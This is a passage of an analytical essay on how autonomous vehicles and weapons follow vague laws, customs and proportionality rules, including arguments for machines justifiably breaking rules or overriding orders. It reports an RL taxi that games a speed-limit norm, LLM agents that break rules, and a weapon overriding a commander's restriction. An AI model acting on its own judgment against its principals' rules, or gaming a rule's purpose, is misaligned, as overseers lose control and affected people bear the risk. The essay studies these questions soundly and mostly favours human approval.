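None of them contains a number. The government considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but rejected the idea because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. Collision data also becomes available only after the vehicle is on the road, and some police forces have had trouble collecting it.

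The statistics support this decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that American drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or about every 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. A system as dangerous as human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident. Testing whether a system is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software could mean repeating the test.

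Judging behaviour instead avoids the wait but keeps the vague terms. Under the draft, action should be "safe, timely and contextually appropriate" and vehicles should be "considerate" around pedestrians and cyclists. Unlike a formula, such words can be applied by a regulator to situations nobody foresaw, but a manufacturer cannot calculate in advance whether its car will pass. Participants in government workshops on the standard also tended to find "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

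The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Examiners already assess human drivers, so the standard could draw on existing practice. It can also be combined with a formula like the one in RSS, which would set the following distance while an examiner judges whether its parameters suit the road.

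Britain has not adopted the principles yet. The consultation ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood told Parliament that the final version would come before it in 2027. The text was still a draft when members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, a debate reported in Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026). The government expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025). An international regulation with almost the same standard could come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

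### Customs nobody wrote down

Unlike vague laws, customs have no text, and recordings of traffic are an uncertain guide to them because a common habit is not always a social norm. Speeding and tailgating were both common in the German motorway recordings. Speeding with the flow can be a custom, since other drivers expect it, but hardly anybody expects tailgating, and the driver in front usually resents it. A system trained on the recordings would treat both simply as frequent behaviour.

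Designers could use signs of disapproval, such as honking, flashed headlights or angry overtaking, to tell the two apart. These signs are unreliable, though, because drivers also get annoyed at cyclists who are doing nothing wrong.

Prakken considers driving slightly over the speed limit to keep up with traffic illegal but socially acceptable. The British draft makes no exception for this custom. Its principle on traffic law explicitly includes speed limits, and its principle on territory requires any data on human driving to represent people who follow the rules. A company therefore could not defend a speeding car by showing that British drivers speed. One respondent to the government warned, however, that excessively cautious vehicles could provoke more aggressive driving by people around them.

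Pedestrians who want to cross a road customarily make eye contact with the driver to check that they have been seen. Prakken lists interpreting gestures and eye contact among the abilities a car needs, and calls it a hard problem for machines. Pedestrians also cannot make eye contact with a driverless car. The legal scholars Harry Surden and Mary-Anne Williams have proposed that cars signal to people that they have been detected and what the car is about to do.

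Such signals only help if people understand them, and their meaning varies. British drivers often flash their headlights to let somebody go first, although the Highway Code says that flashing should only alert others to one's presence. Dutch regulations allow light signals only to avert danger, so the same flash would be unlawful there. An autonomous car should recognise the custom in both countries, but that doesn't mean it should flash its own headlights this way.

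Where a lane ends, drivers in many countries each let one car merge, and other drivers gesture rudely at anyone who closes the gap. German traffic law has made this custom a duty. Elsewhere, a car that waits for a completely free gap may wait a long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar case to show that an interpretation of careful driving can be valid but useless. A car that may change lanes only when no other driver has to adjust will block traffic.

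### Measuring how considerate a driver is

To merge into a small gap, a car has to predict whether the driver behind the gap will slow down. Some drivers do and others speed up. Social value orientation is a measure from psychology that captures this difference as an angle. Psychologists find a person's angle by asking how he or she would divide money with a stranger. The value of an outcome to that person is then

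cos(φ) × own benefit + sin(φ) × the other person's benefit

where φ is the angle. At 0 degrees only one's own benefit counts. At 45 degrees both count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's does. A negative angle describes somebody who gains satisfaction from the other's loss.

Suppose that letting a car in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. For a purely selfish driver, the value of letting the car in is −2, so the driver closes the gap. At 45 degrees the value is about 0.71 × (−2 + 5) = 2.1, so the driver slows down. The decision switches at about 22 degrees, where the weighted delay and the weighted time saved cancel out.

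Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, built this measure into a driving system. The software tracks another driver's movements and estimates the angle that best explains them. It then models the encounter as a game in which each driver chooses the best response to the others, and uses the solution to predict the other drivers' paths and plan its own. On recordings of American motorway traffic, including the angle reduced errors in predicted paths by 25%.

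Better predictions are useful for safety because they mean fewer surprises, but they do not establish how the car ought to use them. A car that can identify considerate drivers can also cut in front of them, expecting them to brake. The RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken, forbids the car from relying on their braking.

A designer must also choose the car's own angle. At 0 degrees it would never let another driver in out of courtesy, but a car set to 90 degrees would let everyone in and might never reach its destination. Because only the passengers pay for the ride, a company has a commercial reason to choose a low angle.

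### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Robotaxis used to be known for their timidity. Prakken cites a 2014 description of how Google's car fell back on slow, extra-cautious driving at a four-way stop that was missing from its map. By late 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was trying to change this. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo product manager said that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that it needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

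The company's statement is good evidence of its intention, but evidence of the effect is weaker because it comes mostly from what passengers and other drivers noticed. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but the car could just as easily have missed a sign as been driving more assertively. A much better test would compare the smallest gap in oncoming traffic that the cars accept for a left turn before and after a software release.

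Reports from 2026 differ on whether driverless cars are too assertive or too hesitant. The Waymo car that tried to pass a police traffic break in November looked assertive, but it may have misread the scene. In London, where companies are testing cars with safety drivers, the complaints are mostly about hesitation. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) heard of hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres that put people at risk. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. This is a single sighting by a declared sceptic, but it is consistent with what the committee heard.

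Whether assertiveness is a fault depends on what the car does. Moving forward at a four-way stop when it is the car's turn is lawful and helps other drivers by showing them what the car will do. A confident U-turn past a sign forbidding it is still unlawful. Many cases fall between these two, such as turning through a gap so small that an oncoming driver has to ease off the accelerator.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an attempt to separate assertive driving, which it permits, from aggressive driving, which it forbids. The paper calls both concepts social because they depend on what a particular society accepts. Taking a gap that makes an oncoming driver slow down a little may be normal in one city and outrageous in another. The parameters of RSS would then have to differ between the two cities, and a company that makes its cars more assertive is in effect choosing those parameters.

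### Whose customs to copy

Customs vary from place to place, so a designer has to decide which to build in. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest study of how moral opinions about driverless cars vary, which was run on a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

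Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied across three broad clusters of countries, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included Japan and other Asian countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. But the participants chose to take part, and many were young, educated men, so the results do not represent whole populations.

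One could draw the following argument from these findings:

1. Driverless cars will sometimes be unable to avoid killing somebody, and their software will then determine whom.
2. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whom the software should save.
3. People in different countries disagree about this.
4. People should not have to live with machines that violate their own community's moral views.
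5. So a car should follow the moral preferences of the country where it drives.

The researchers did not go this far. They wanted policymakers to know about public opinion, without being bound to follow it.

Prakken challenges the importance of such dilemmas. He was replying to an earlier study, from 2016, by three of the same researchers, in which a car had to kill either a pedestrian or its own passenger, but his reply applies here too. Such situations hardly ever occur in Dutch case law. The closest he found involved a driver who swerved at night to avoid a deer and crashed into another car. Courts mostly examine how much care a driver took to avoid getting into such a situation. Prakken therefore argues that designers should work first on careful, anticipatory driving that does not slow traffic too much.

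An example shows why this reply is strong. A car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a child steps out 15 metres ahead. Suppose the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h it needs 19 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 29 km/h, unless it swerved into somebody else. At 30 km/h it stops after 8.5 metres. Participants in the Moral Machine choose what the car should do once it is too late to stop, but the choice of speed a few seconds earlier determines whether the dilemma arises.

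Dutch liability law supports this emphasis. It requires drivers to anticipate mistakes by cyclists and pedestrians, especially near bus stops and crossings. Courts almost never excuse a driver who hits a child under 14, even if the child ran out carelessly.

A defender of the argument can answer that anticipation makes dilemmas rarer but does not eliminate them. With hundreds of thousands of robotaxi rides a week, even very rare situations will eventually occur. This defends the first premise better than the second, because a real car can seldom predict whether swerving will kill anyone, let alone who would die or how old they are. A simple policy of braking hard and staying in lane may do as well as any ranking of victims.

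A better version of the objection is that cars distribute risk in ordinary driving, long before any crash. A car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road can leave more room, which is safer for the cyclist but riskier for the car's passengers if a lorry is coming. The car makes such choices thousands of times a day, and anticipating hazards is not enough to settle them, because each choice makes one person safer at another's expense. The British draft reflects this problem in its principle on safety for all, under which vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. "Disproportionate" is a vague standard, like the one that limits civilian harm in war.

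The fourth premise is the weakest, because a widely held preference can still be unfair to those it puts at risk. A German government commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by personal features such as age or sex, although most visitors to the Moral Machine would have saved the young. The people with most at stake may also have the least influence over local custom. Drivers largely set the customs of the road, while pedestrians and cyclists suffer most when those customs are dangerous.

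An autonomous car has to know all the local road customs to predict what people will do. A Dutch court has remarked that cyclists riding without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam, and a car there should expect them. There is also a good case for copying customs that only settle who goes first, such as taking turns at a merge, because a car that departs from them causes confusion and gains nothing. It is harder to decide whether the car should speed with the flow of traffic. Doing so helps drivers coordinate, but it also makes any crash worse for pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to it.

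## When a machine should break a rule

A driver who speeds to keep up with traffic breaks the law to follow custom. Drivers have a better reason to break a rule when obeying it would defeat its purpose. A justified violation breaks a rule that still applies, for a reason good enough to make breaking it right.

A driver who relies on a legal exception does not break the rule. Manas and colleagues give the example of a rule that bans crossing a solid line but lets drivers cross with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. Without that exception, the same manoeuvre would be a violation, and somebody would have to decide whether it was justified. A conflict between two legal duties is a separate case. *Normative active inference* (2025) simulates a car that has to change lanes to make way for an emergency vehicle, and treats this as obeying one legal norm instead of another.

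In their work on the Highway Code, Sartor and colleagues separate whether a vehicle broke a rule from whether the circumstances excuse it from the penalty. In *Rules are Made to be Broken* (2016), Bench-Capon and Modgil say a justified violator can either accept the penalty as a reasonable price or expect the authorities to waive it. A waiver requires the authorities to agree that the breach was justified, and those who imprisoned Gandhi and Mandela did not agree. Treating penalties as a price also has a drawback when the violator is a company, because a rich company could pay to break rules merely to save time.

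### A rule and its purpose

A park bans vehicles to keep visitors safe, but if bollards enforce the ban, they also keep out an ambulance that a visitor needs. If there were only a sign, a human ambulance driver could ignore it and go in, but a robot ambulance programmed only with the rule "no vehicles in the park" would still stay out. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare this problem to the theory of the second best in economics, according to which the rules that suit an ideal world may no longer lead to the best result still available once something has gone wrong.

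### Reasoning from values

Value-based reasoning, the method Bench-Capon and Modgil propose for such cases, has six steps:

1. List the relevant states of the world, including the present one.
2. List the joint actions. A joint action consists of one action by each agent at the same time, whether or not they are cooperating.
3. Work out which state each joint action leads to. This change of state is called a transition.
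4. Label each transition with the values it promotes (+), demotes (−) or leaves unchanged (=).
5. Turn the labels into arguments. A promoted value is a reason for an action, and a demoted value is a reason against it.
6. Rank the values and work out which arguments survive.

If q is the present state and j is a joint action, τ(q, j) is the next state, q′. For each value v, the label δ(q, q′, v) is +, − or =. The model uses joint actions because no agent controls the outcome alone. When a car pulls out to overtake, for example, the outcome also depends on what the oncoming driver does.

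A ranking of values is called an audience, after the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's idea that whether an argument is acceptable depends on its audience. One argument attacks another if it gives a reason to reject it. The attack defeats the other argument for an audience only if that audience ranks the attacking argument's value at least as high as the other's.

Suppose one argument is that the ambulance should enter the park to save a life, and another is that it should stay out to preserve the visitors' peace and quiet. These arguments attack each other. For an audience that ranks life above quiet, the first argument defeats the second, and the second's attack on the first fails. An audience with the opposite ranking keeps the ambulance out. Each audience is left with exactly one set of acceptable arguments, as long as no arguments based on the same value attack each other in a circle.

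### Passing an obstacle

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to a car that meets a stationary obstacle in its lane on a British road, where people drive on the left. The rule to keep left serves safety and progress (keeping traffic moving). The car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. An oncoming vehicle has the same five options, so there are 25 joint actions. The values are each vehicle's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

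Four digits describe each state. The first records the obstacle (0 for none, 1 for slow-moving, 2 for stationary). The second records oncoming traffic (0 for none, 1 for a vehicle that can stop safely, 2 for one that cannot). The third is 0 if the car itself can stop safely, and the fourth is 0 if there has been no collision. The example starts in state 2100, so both vehicles can stop. Leaving aside any harm that the oncoming driver causes alone, the outcomes are:

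| The car | The oncoming vehicle | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| continues or slows | does anything | the car's progress and safety, because it hits the obstacle |
| stops | does anything | the car's progress |
| changes lane | continues or slows | the progress and safety of both, in a head-on collision |
| changes lane | stops | the other vehicle's progress |
| changes lane | changes lane | the other vehicle's progress and safety |
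| changes lane | mounts the pavement | possibly pedestrians' safety |
| mounts the pavement | does anything | possibly pedestrians' safety |

In the first two rows the car obeys the rule, and each time it loses progress, one of the two things the rule is supposed to promote. This is a reason to consider a violation. The main arguments are:

- **A:** change lane, to make progress.
- **B:** do not change lane, because a head-on collision would harm people in both vehicles.
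- **C:** mount the pavement, to make progress.
- **D:** do not mount the pavement, because the car might hit pedestrians.

B attacks A, and D attacks C. Both attacks succeed for an audience that ranks safety above progress, so the car stops. They fail for an audience that puts progress first, so the car may pull out, relying on the oncoming driver to be less reckless and stop. If the oncoming vehicle cannot stop (state 2200), even this audience has good reason to wait, since a crash would end the car's progress too.

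When there is no oncoming vehicle to collide with (state 2000), B disappears and nothing opposes A. The safety-first audience now accepts changing lane but still rejects driving on the pavement. The progress-first audience accepts both, but changing lane is better because it gains the same progress without endangering pedestrians. The method therefore recommends breaking the rule, and doing so by changing lane rather than driving on the pavement.

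A lawyer might say that moving right to pass a parked car is an exception to the rule, not a violation, because British drivers are allowed to do it. In *When and How to Violate Norms* (2016), Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately ignore this distinction and count every departure from the main rule as a violation, because no list of exceptions can be complete. In a clearer case, which Prakken calls illegal but socially acceptable, a driver passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming.

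A more serious weakness is that the labels record only whether a transition promotes or demotes a value, not by how much. An oncoming car 40 metres away and one 400 metres away could produce the same state and the same argument B, although the nearer car is far more dangerous. Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that the treatment of degrees needs more work, and suggest calculating expected values where the other driver's response is uncertain. Strict rankings of rules have the same weakness, because they don't distinguish small breaches from large ones.

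### The case for machines that can disobey

The general argument for giving machines this ability can be set out as follows:

1. Rules serve purposes.
2. Nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case.
3. So following a rule will sometimes defeat its purpose.
4. In such cases it is better to break the rule.
5. Machines that act in the open world will meet such cases.
6. So these machines should be able to recognise such cases and break the rule.

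The second premise is hard to deny, because even the rule that birds fly needs many exceptions. The fifth is also plausible. It covers cars and weapons, and perhaps software that blocks an urgent search of restricted data. The other steps are more controversial.

The first premise leaves out that rules are useful partly because people expect each other to follow them. Prakken notes that reasoning from first principles is undesirable in traffic, where people need clear and precise rules to coordinate. Even if a car had an excellent reason for every violation, it could still cause a crash by surprising someone.

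Designers can include predictability among the values, so that a machine breaks a rule only when the benefit outweighs the surprise it causes. Bench-Capon and Modgil also don't want machines to rethink every decision. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that wise people think hard about a difficult case once and then store the answer as a rule for similar cases. But a machine then needs a way to detect unusual cases without fully analysing every case.

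Explaining a violation can reduce the damage it does to trust. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), agents in a simulated pandemic gave reasons when they broke a norm, choosing information that fitted their own values and those of the agents they met. This improved social experience. Explanations would help less on the road, where a car has no time to give one to an oncoming driver.

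Prakken accepts that ethical reasons can override a traffic rule, but argues that the law usually allows for them already. A general Dutch principle on emergencies, for example, permits driving a wounded person through a red light when necessary. Where no statute provides an exception, courts can apply unwritten principles. An American court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had killed, because nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. A machine that followed the whole law, including these principles, would seldom need to break it.

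In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh (2023) looked to court cases for criteria for justified deviation, and one of their main examples supports Prakken. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a 1910 Vermont case, a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity justified using the dock and that this was not trespass, so the man had not broken the law.

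However, the law does not always excuse people who break a rule out of necessity. Victorian England transported people overseas for stealing food, and Dutch courts seldom accept exceptional circumstances as a defence to liability for traffic accidents. More importantly for a designer, judging necessity means weighing the rule's purpose against the passenger's life, which is the kind of reasoning Bench-Capon and Modgil propose. Prakken's objection therefore affects who is fined more than it affects what the software must be able to do.

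A machine that can break rules for good reasons will also break them when it wrongly detects a good reason. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses because the software wrongly judged that they were in the way. Suppose that one red light in 10,000 presents a real emergency that justifies driving through. The software detects all of these, but also wrongly detects an emergency at one in 1,000 of the other lights. In a million red lights, it would commit 100 justified violations and about 1,000 unjustified ones, so roughly ten out of eleven violations would be mistakes despite the low error rate.

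This is the most damaging objection, and it applies to the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Even if breaking a rule is better in certain cases, it may be worse to build a machine that tries to identify them. Whether it is worse depends on how common the cases are, how often the machine is wrong, and how much harm each kind of error does. Letting a car cross an empty lane at walking pace to pass a parked van is easy to justify, because such vans are common and a mistake is usually harmless, but letting it drive through red lights probably isn't justified.

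The method's answers depend on the ranking of values, which somebody has to supply. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving it from court decisions, for instance by searching for the ranking that best explains a set of judgments. They also suggest using stories with a moral, but these can support different rankings. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant lets the idle grasshopper starve, whereas the father in the parable of the prodigal son feeds a son who has wasted his inheritance. They represent both stories with the same states and actions, but justice comes first in the fable and mercy in the parable.

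Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon earlier proposed ruling out any ranking that puts a minor value of one's own above a more important value of somebody else. Under this rule, a driver could not rank their own progress above other people's safety. Several acceptable rankings will often remain, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think some diversity among agents could be useful. On the road it could also be dangerous, since drivers need to predict each other.

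### Stricter tests for breaking a rule

Researchers have since tried to make violations harder to justify. Singh and Singh propose three tests, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a car drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, the objective test is whether evidence shows that a collision was imminent. The subjective test is whether the car believed that one was imminent. The practical test is whether the manoeuvre was sensible in the circumstances, for example whether it made sense to risk several head-on crashes to avoid a minor one.

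The tests help sort good reasons for breaking a rule from bad ones. Singh and Singh list promoting a passenger's values as a possible reason, and imagine a car that drives at night without headlights so that neighbours cannot see when its passenger comes and goes. The passenger's wish for privacy may be sincere, but the car would surely fail the practical test.

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built a similar check into characters controlled by language models in a simulated town. The model scores each situation from 1 to 100 on five things: the risk of getting caught, how many others are obeying the rule, what people think one ought to do, the benefit of a violation, and its legitimacy. Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative would work as well. If the legitimacy score is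 below the character's threshold, the character must obey, however large the benefit. In one example, the score was 78 when a character faced a fire, and the character broke a traffic rule. The next day, at the same junction but with no fire, the score was 18 and the character obeyed.

Yehia and colleagues tested the system in three scenarios with four language models. The characters broke rules only when something justified it, broke only the rule that was in the way, and obeyed it again afterwards. They also obeyed traffic officers even when the legitimacy score was high. When the researchers removed the legitimacy check, the characters failed in much the same ways as characters without the system.

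This is good evidence that a separate check prevents violations committed out of convenience or imitation. But the aim was believable human behaviour, so each character's threshold for breaking a rule depends on its personality. A risk-taker needs less justification, which a car designer would not want. The same language model produces the reason for a violation and checks whether it is good enough, so a misreading of the scene could corrupt both.

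Experts on automated driving seem willing to accept limited violations of traffic law. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them about a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger risked being late for a meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law when strict obedience would undermine other important values. However, the lines are also there for safety. They often mark places where drivers cannot see far ahead, so a lane that looks empty may not stay empty.

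### Learning agents that argue about rules

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error, with arguments that interested parties make about norms. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis need to stop for passengers, and the police reply that there is a parking space nearby. The reply defeats the company's argument, so the ban applies. A taxi that stops anyway receives a violation signal, separate from its reward.

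For each action, the agent learns to estimate both the future reward and the number of future violations. Alcaraz gives these invented figures:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent first minimises violations and therefore chooses *a*. An agent with a tolerance of 0.3 keeps both *a* and *c*, then picks *c* because it has the higher reward. Alcaraz rejects the simpler method of subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a large enough reward could then outweigh any violation.

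In a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, the strict taxi learned to earn 77 of the 79 points available without violations. On another map, a taxi with a tolerance of one violation cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict one. The violation was not justified, because the shortcut only increased the taxi's reward and did nothing for pedestrian safety, which is presumably the reason for the rule. A tolerance limits how much an agent may break the rules, whether or not the agent has a good reason.

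The experiments also showed that an agent can defeat the purpose of a speed limit without breaking any rule. In one version, the taxi was penalised for waiting only after it had picked up a passenger, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to speed. The agent learned to wait until evening before collecting anyone. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The ambulance has to break a rule to serve its purpose, but this taxi broke none, so a system that checks only for violations would miss the problem.

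### Weapons that refuse and weapons that override

Suppose an officer orders a weapon to attack a building, but its software identifies the building as a working hospital and blocks the attack. International law does not excuse soldiers who carry out manifestly unlawful orders, so a soldier who refused would be following the law. The weapon would likewise be complying with the law, even though it overrode the officer's order.

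Now suppose the commander has forbidden all attacks within 300 metres of the hospital. The weapon detects a rocket crew inside this zone, apparently about to fire on a crowded town. The restriction is meant to protect civilians, but an attack might save more of them than it killed. The argument for attacking has the same form as the argument for letting the ambulance into the park. Value-based reasoning treats refusing and overriding alike, because in both cases the machine departs from an instruction to promote a higher-ranking value.

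There are nevertheless good reasons to allow the refusal and forbid the override. A machine can establish that an attack is unlawful by finding one condition that it fails, but to establish that an attack is lawful, it has to assess every condition correctly, including the identity of the target and the expected harm to civilians. The commander may also have information that the software lacks, such as that patients are sheltering near the rocket crew.

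The errors also differ in whether they can be corrected. If the weapon wrongly refuses to attack, the officer can check the target and use another weapon, but nobody can undo the deaths of protected people if it wrongly overrides the restriction. The law makes a similar distinction for people. Singh and Singh point out that it makes room for conscientious objectors, who refuse to fight. It gives soldiers no right to attack on their own initiative where their commander has forbidden it.

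Refusing to fire can also be dangerous. If a ship's defensive gun mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner and holds its fire, the crew may die before anyone can intervene. The crew therefore needs a quick way to overrule the gun. An enemy could also try to trick the gun into holding its fire. These problems weaken the case for letting defensive weapons refuse, but they are no reason to let a weapon attack where its commander has forbidden it.

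A sensible design would therefore let the weapon refuse an order and report its reason, but make attacks outside its limits impossible without a person's approval. This would regiment the limits on attacks but not obedience to orders. Designers also cannot simply apply a rule of obedience from the road to war. The characters in the simulated town obeyed officers even when they had a strong reason not to. That is sensible at a junction, but a weapon built that way would follow an order to bomb the hospital.

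## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Even when a weapon has correctly identified a lawful target, the rule may prohibit firing it because of the people nearby. Suppose an enemy command post is on the top floor of a block of flats. The post is a military objective, so the duty of distinction does not protect it, but an attack would probably kill families on the floors below.

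### The rule in Additional Protocol I

Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, traces the proportionality rule to three places in Additional Protocol I. Article 51 bans disproportionate attacks as a form of indiscriminate attack. Article 57 forbids planners to launch them and requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that the rule is also customary law in both civil wars and wars between countries.

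Harm is "expected" if a commander could reasonably have foreseen it. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 expert meeting, stresses that commanders must judge by the information reasonably available at the time. An attack may therefore have been lawful even if a bus unexpectedly drove past the target a second before impact, and it may have been unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

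A strike can also cause foreseeable harm later. The philosopher Zając (2023) gives the example of a strike on a bridge that damages the power plant next to it. Some people then die of treatable illnesses because their phones have run out of power and they cannot call an ambulance. Zając thinks planners must count these deaths, though some lawyers may read the law more narrowly.

A "concrete and direct military advantage" is a real and specific gain, such as taking ground or weakening enemy forces. An army may not count the hope that bombing will ruin the enemy's economy or break its people's will. In a coordinated operation, the relevant gain is that of the whole attack, since destroying one of three bridges may achieve nothing by itself.

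The rule against "excessive" civilian harm sets no numerical limit. Zając thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is usually excessive and that killing one usually isn't, but there is a large grey area in between. Lawyers also disagree about doubtful cases. Many hold that only a clear imbalance breaks the rule, whereas the legal scholar Adil Haque argues that soldiers have an ethical duty not to attack unless the attack is clearly proportionate.

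Two other rules of international law are also called proportionality. Proportionality in self-defence concerns a country's use of force as a whole, which must be proportionate to the attack it suffered and to the aim of stopping it. A country can satisfy this rule in a war and still launch individual attacks that kill too many civilians. Under human rights law, police may use lethal force only if it is absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate to a legitimate aim. The suspect's life therefore counts, and police who can safely arrest a sleeping gunman may not shoot him. The proportionality rule for attacks in war covers harm to civilians but not to enemy soldiers.

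### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, from 2009, is a program that checks each attack an armed drone's software proposes and blocks those that break its rules. It works in five steps:

1. Confirm that a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that there is a military need.
2. Confirm that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
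3. Check the prohibitions. If any of them applies, hold fire.
4. Check the obligations. If none of them applies, hold fire.
5. Look for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within the permitted level. If there are none, hold fire.

The prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders on the use of force for a particular mission. One prohibition applies when the drone has identified a target near a cultural landmark. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without such an order, the drone does not fire, even if an attack would be lawful. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor holds fire and sends friendly forces a request to take the person prisoner.

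For the fifth step, each weapon has a set of figures. These are the ones Arkin used for an attack on a small convoy, with distances converted to metres:

| Weapon | Chance of stopping the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.3 m | 0.15 m |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 6 m | 3 m |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 610 m | 152 m |

The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which it could destroy the target. It discards those that break a prohibition, such as a point from which the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining point, it estimates the casualties and damaged buildings within the circles, and it keeps the point with the least harm. It then compares that harm with the maximum allowed for the target's importance, which Arkin graded from 1 to 5. The maximum is no civilian harm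 at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm at level 5. If the harm exceeds the maximum, the program tries the next most effective weapon.

Arkin demonstrated the governor in two simulated missions. In the first, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the second, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point for the GBU-12 bomb that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might die.

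The search is flawed because the program stops at the first weapon that causes acceptable harm. It therefore never evaluated the Hellfire, whose much smaller radius might have spared the taxi. One missile had only a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, but the drone carried four. If their chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59% chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons to minimize civilian harm. A commander could argue that 59% isn't good enough, but the program should at least compare the two options.

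The program also leaves the weighing to whoever grades the target and fills in the table of permitted harm. Zając objects that such tables only move the vagueness into words like "moderate". Also, if "high" harm has no ceiling, an attack on a target at level 5, the top level, passes no matter how many civilians it would kill, which the treaty does not allow.

These demonstrations used no real drone or weapon. Arkin invented the weapon figures and the levels of permitted harm, and assumed that the drone could identify targets accurately. The demonstrations therefore show only that the program follows its own rules. Arkin later told the journalist Hyman that the US defence department gives little or no feedback on finished projects, so he did not know whether the department would use the design.

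### How armies estimate and limit civilian deaths

Armed forces already use software for one part of this work, collateral damage estimation, which predicts the incidental harm from using a particular weapon against a particular target at a particular place and time. Zając describes this as physics rather than ethics, and even critics of autonomous weapons accept that machines can make basic estimates.

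The American method of estimating civilian harm has, in outline, five levels of increasing detail. Analysts first check whether anything civilian lies within a standard distance of the target. If so, they consider more precise weapons, then different fuses or angles of attack, and they stop as soon as the risk is low enough. They estimate deaths only at the fifth level, by multiplying the affected floor area by the number of people usually present per unit of area at that time of day. The occupancy figure is often the weakest part of the estimate, because a house may hold three families who have fled from elsewhere.

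Commanders then compare the estimate with a limit, which Drinkall calls the non-combatant casualty value. If they expect a strike to kill more civilians than the limit, someone more senior must approve it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. Limits can also be much stricter than the law. Gillard notes that NATO set the limit at zero for its air campaign in Libya.

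A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths does not vary with what a strike would achieve. If the limit is five, a strike expected to kill four civilians falls within it whether the target is a senior commander directing an offensive or a minor fighter at home with his family, though the strike on the fighter may well be disproportionate. If the commander's death would end a siege in which hundreds of civilians are starving, even a strike expected to kill six might be lawful, but it would exceed the limit and have to be referred to a higher officer.

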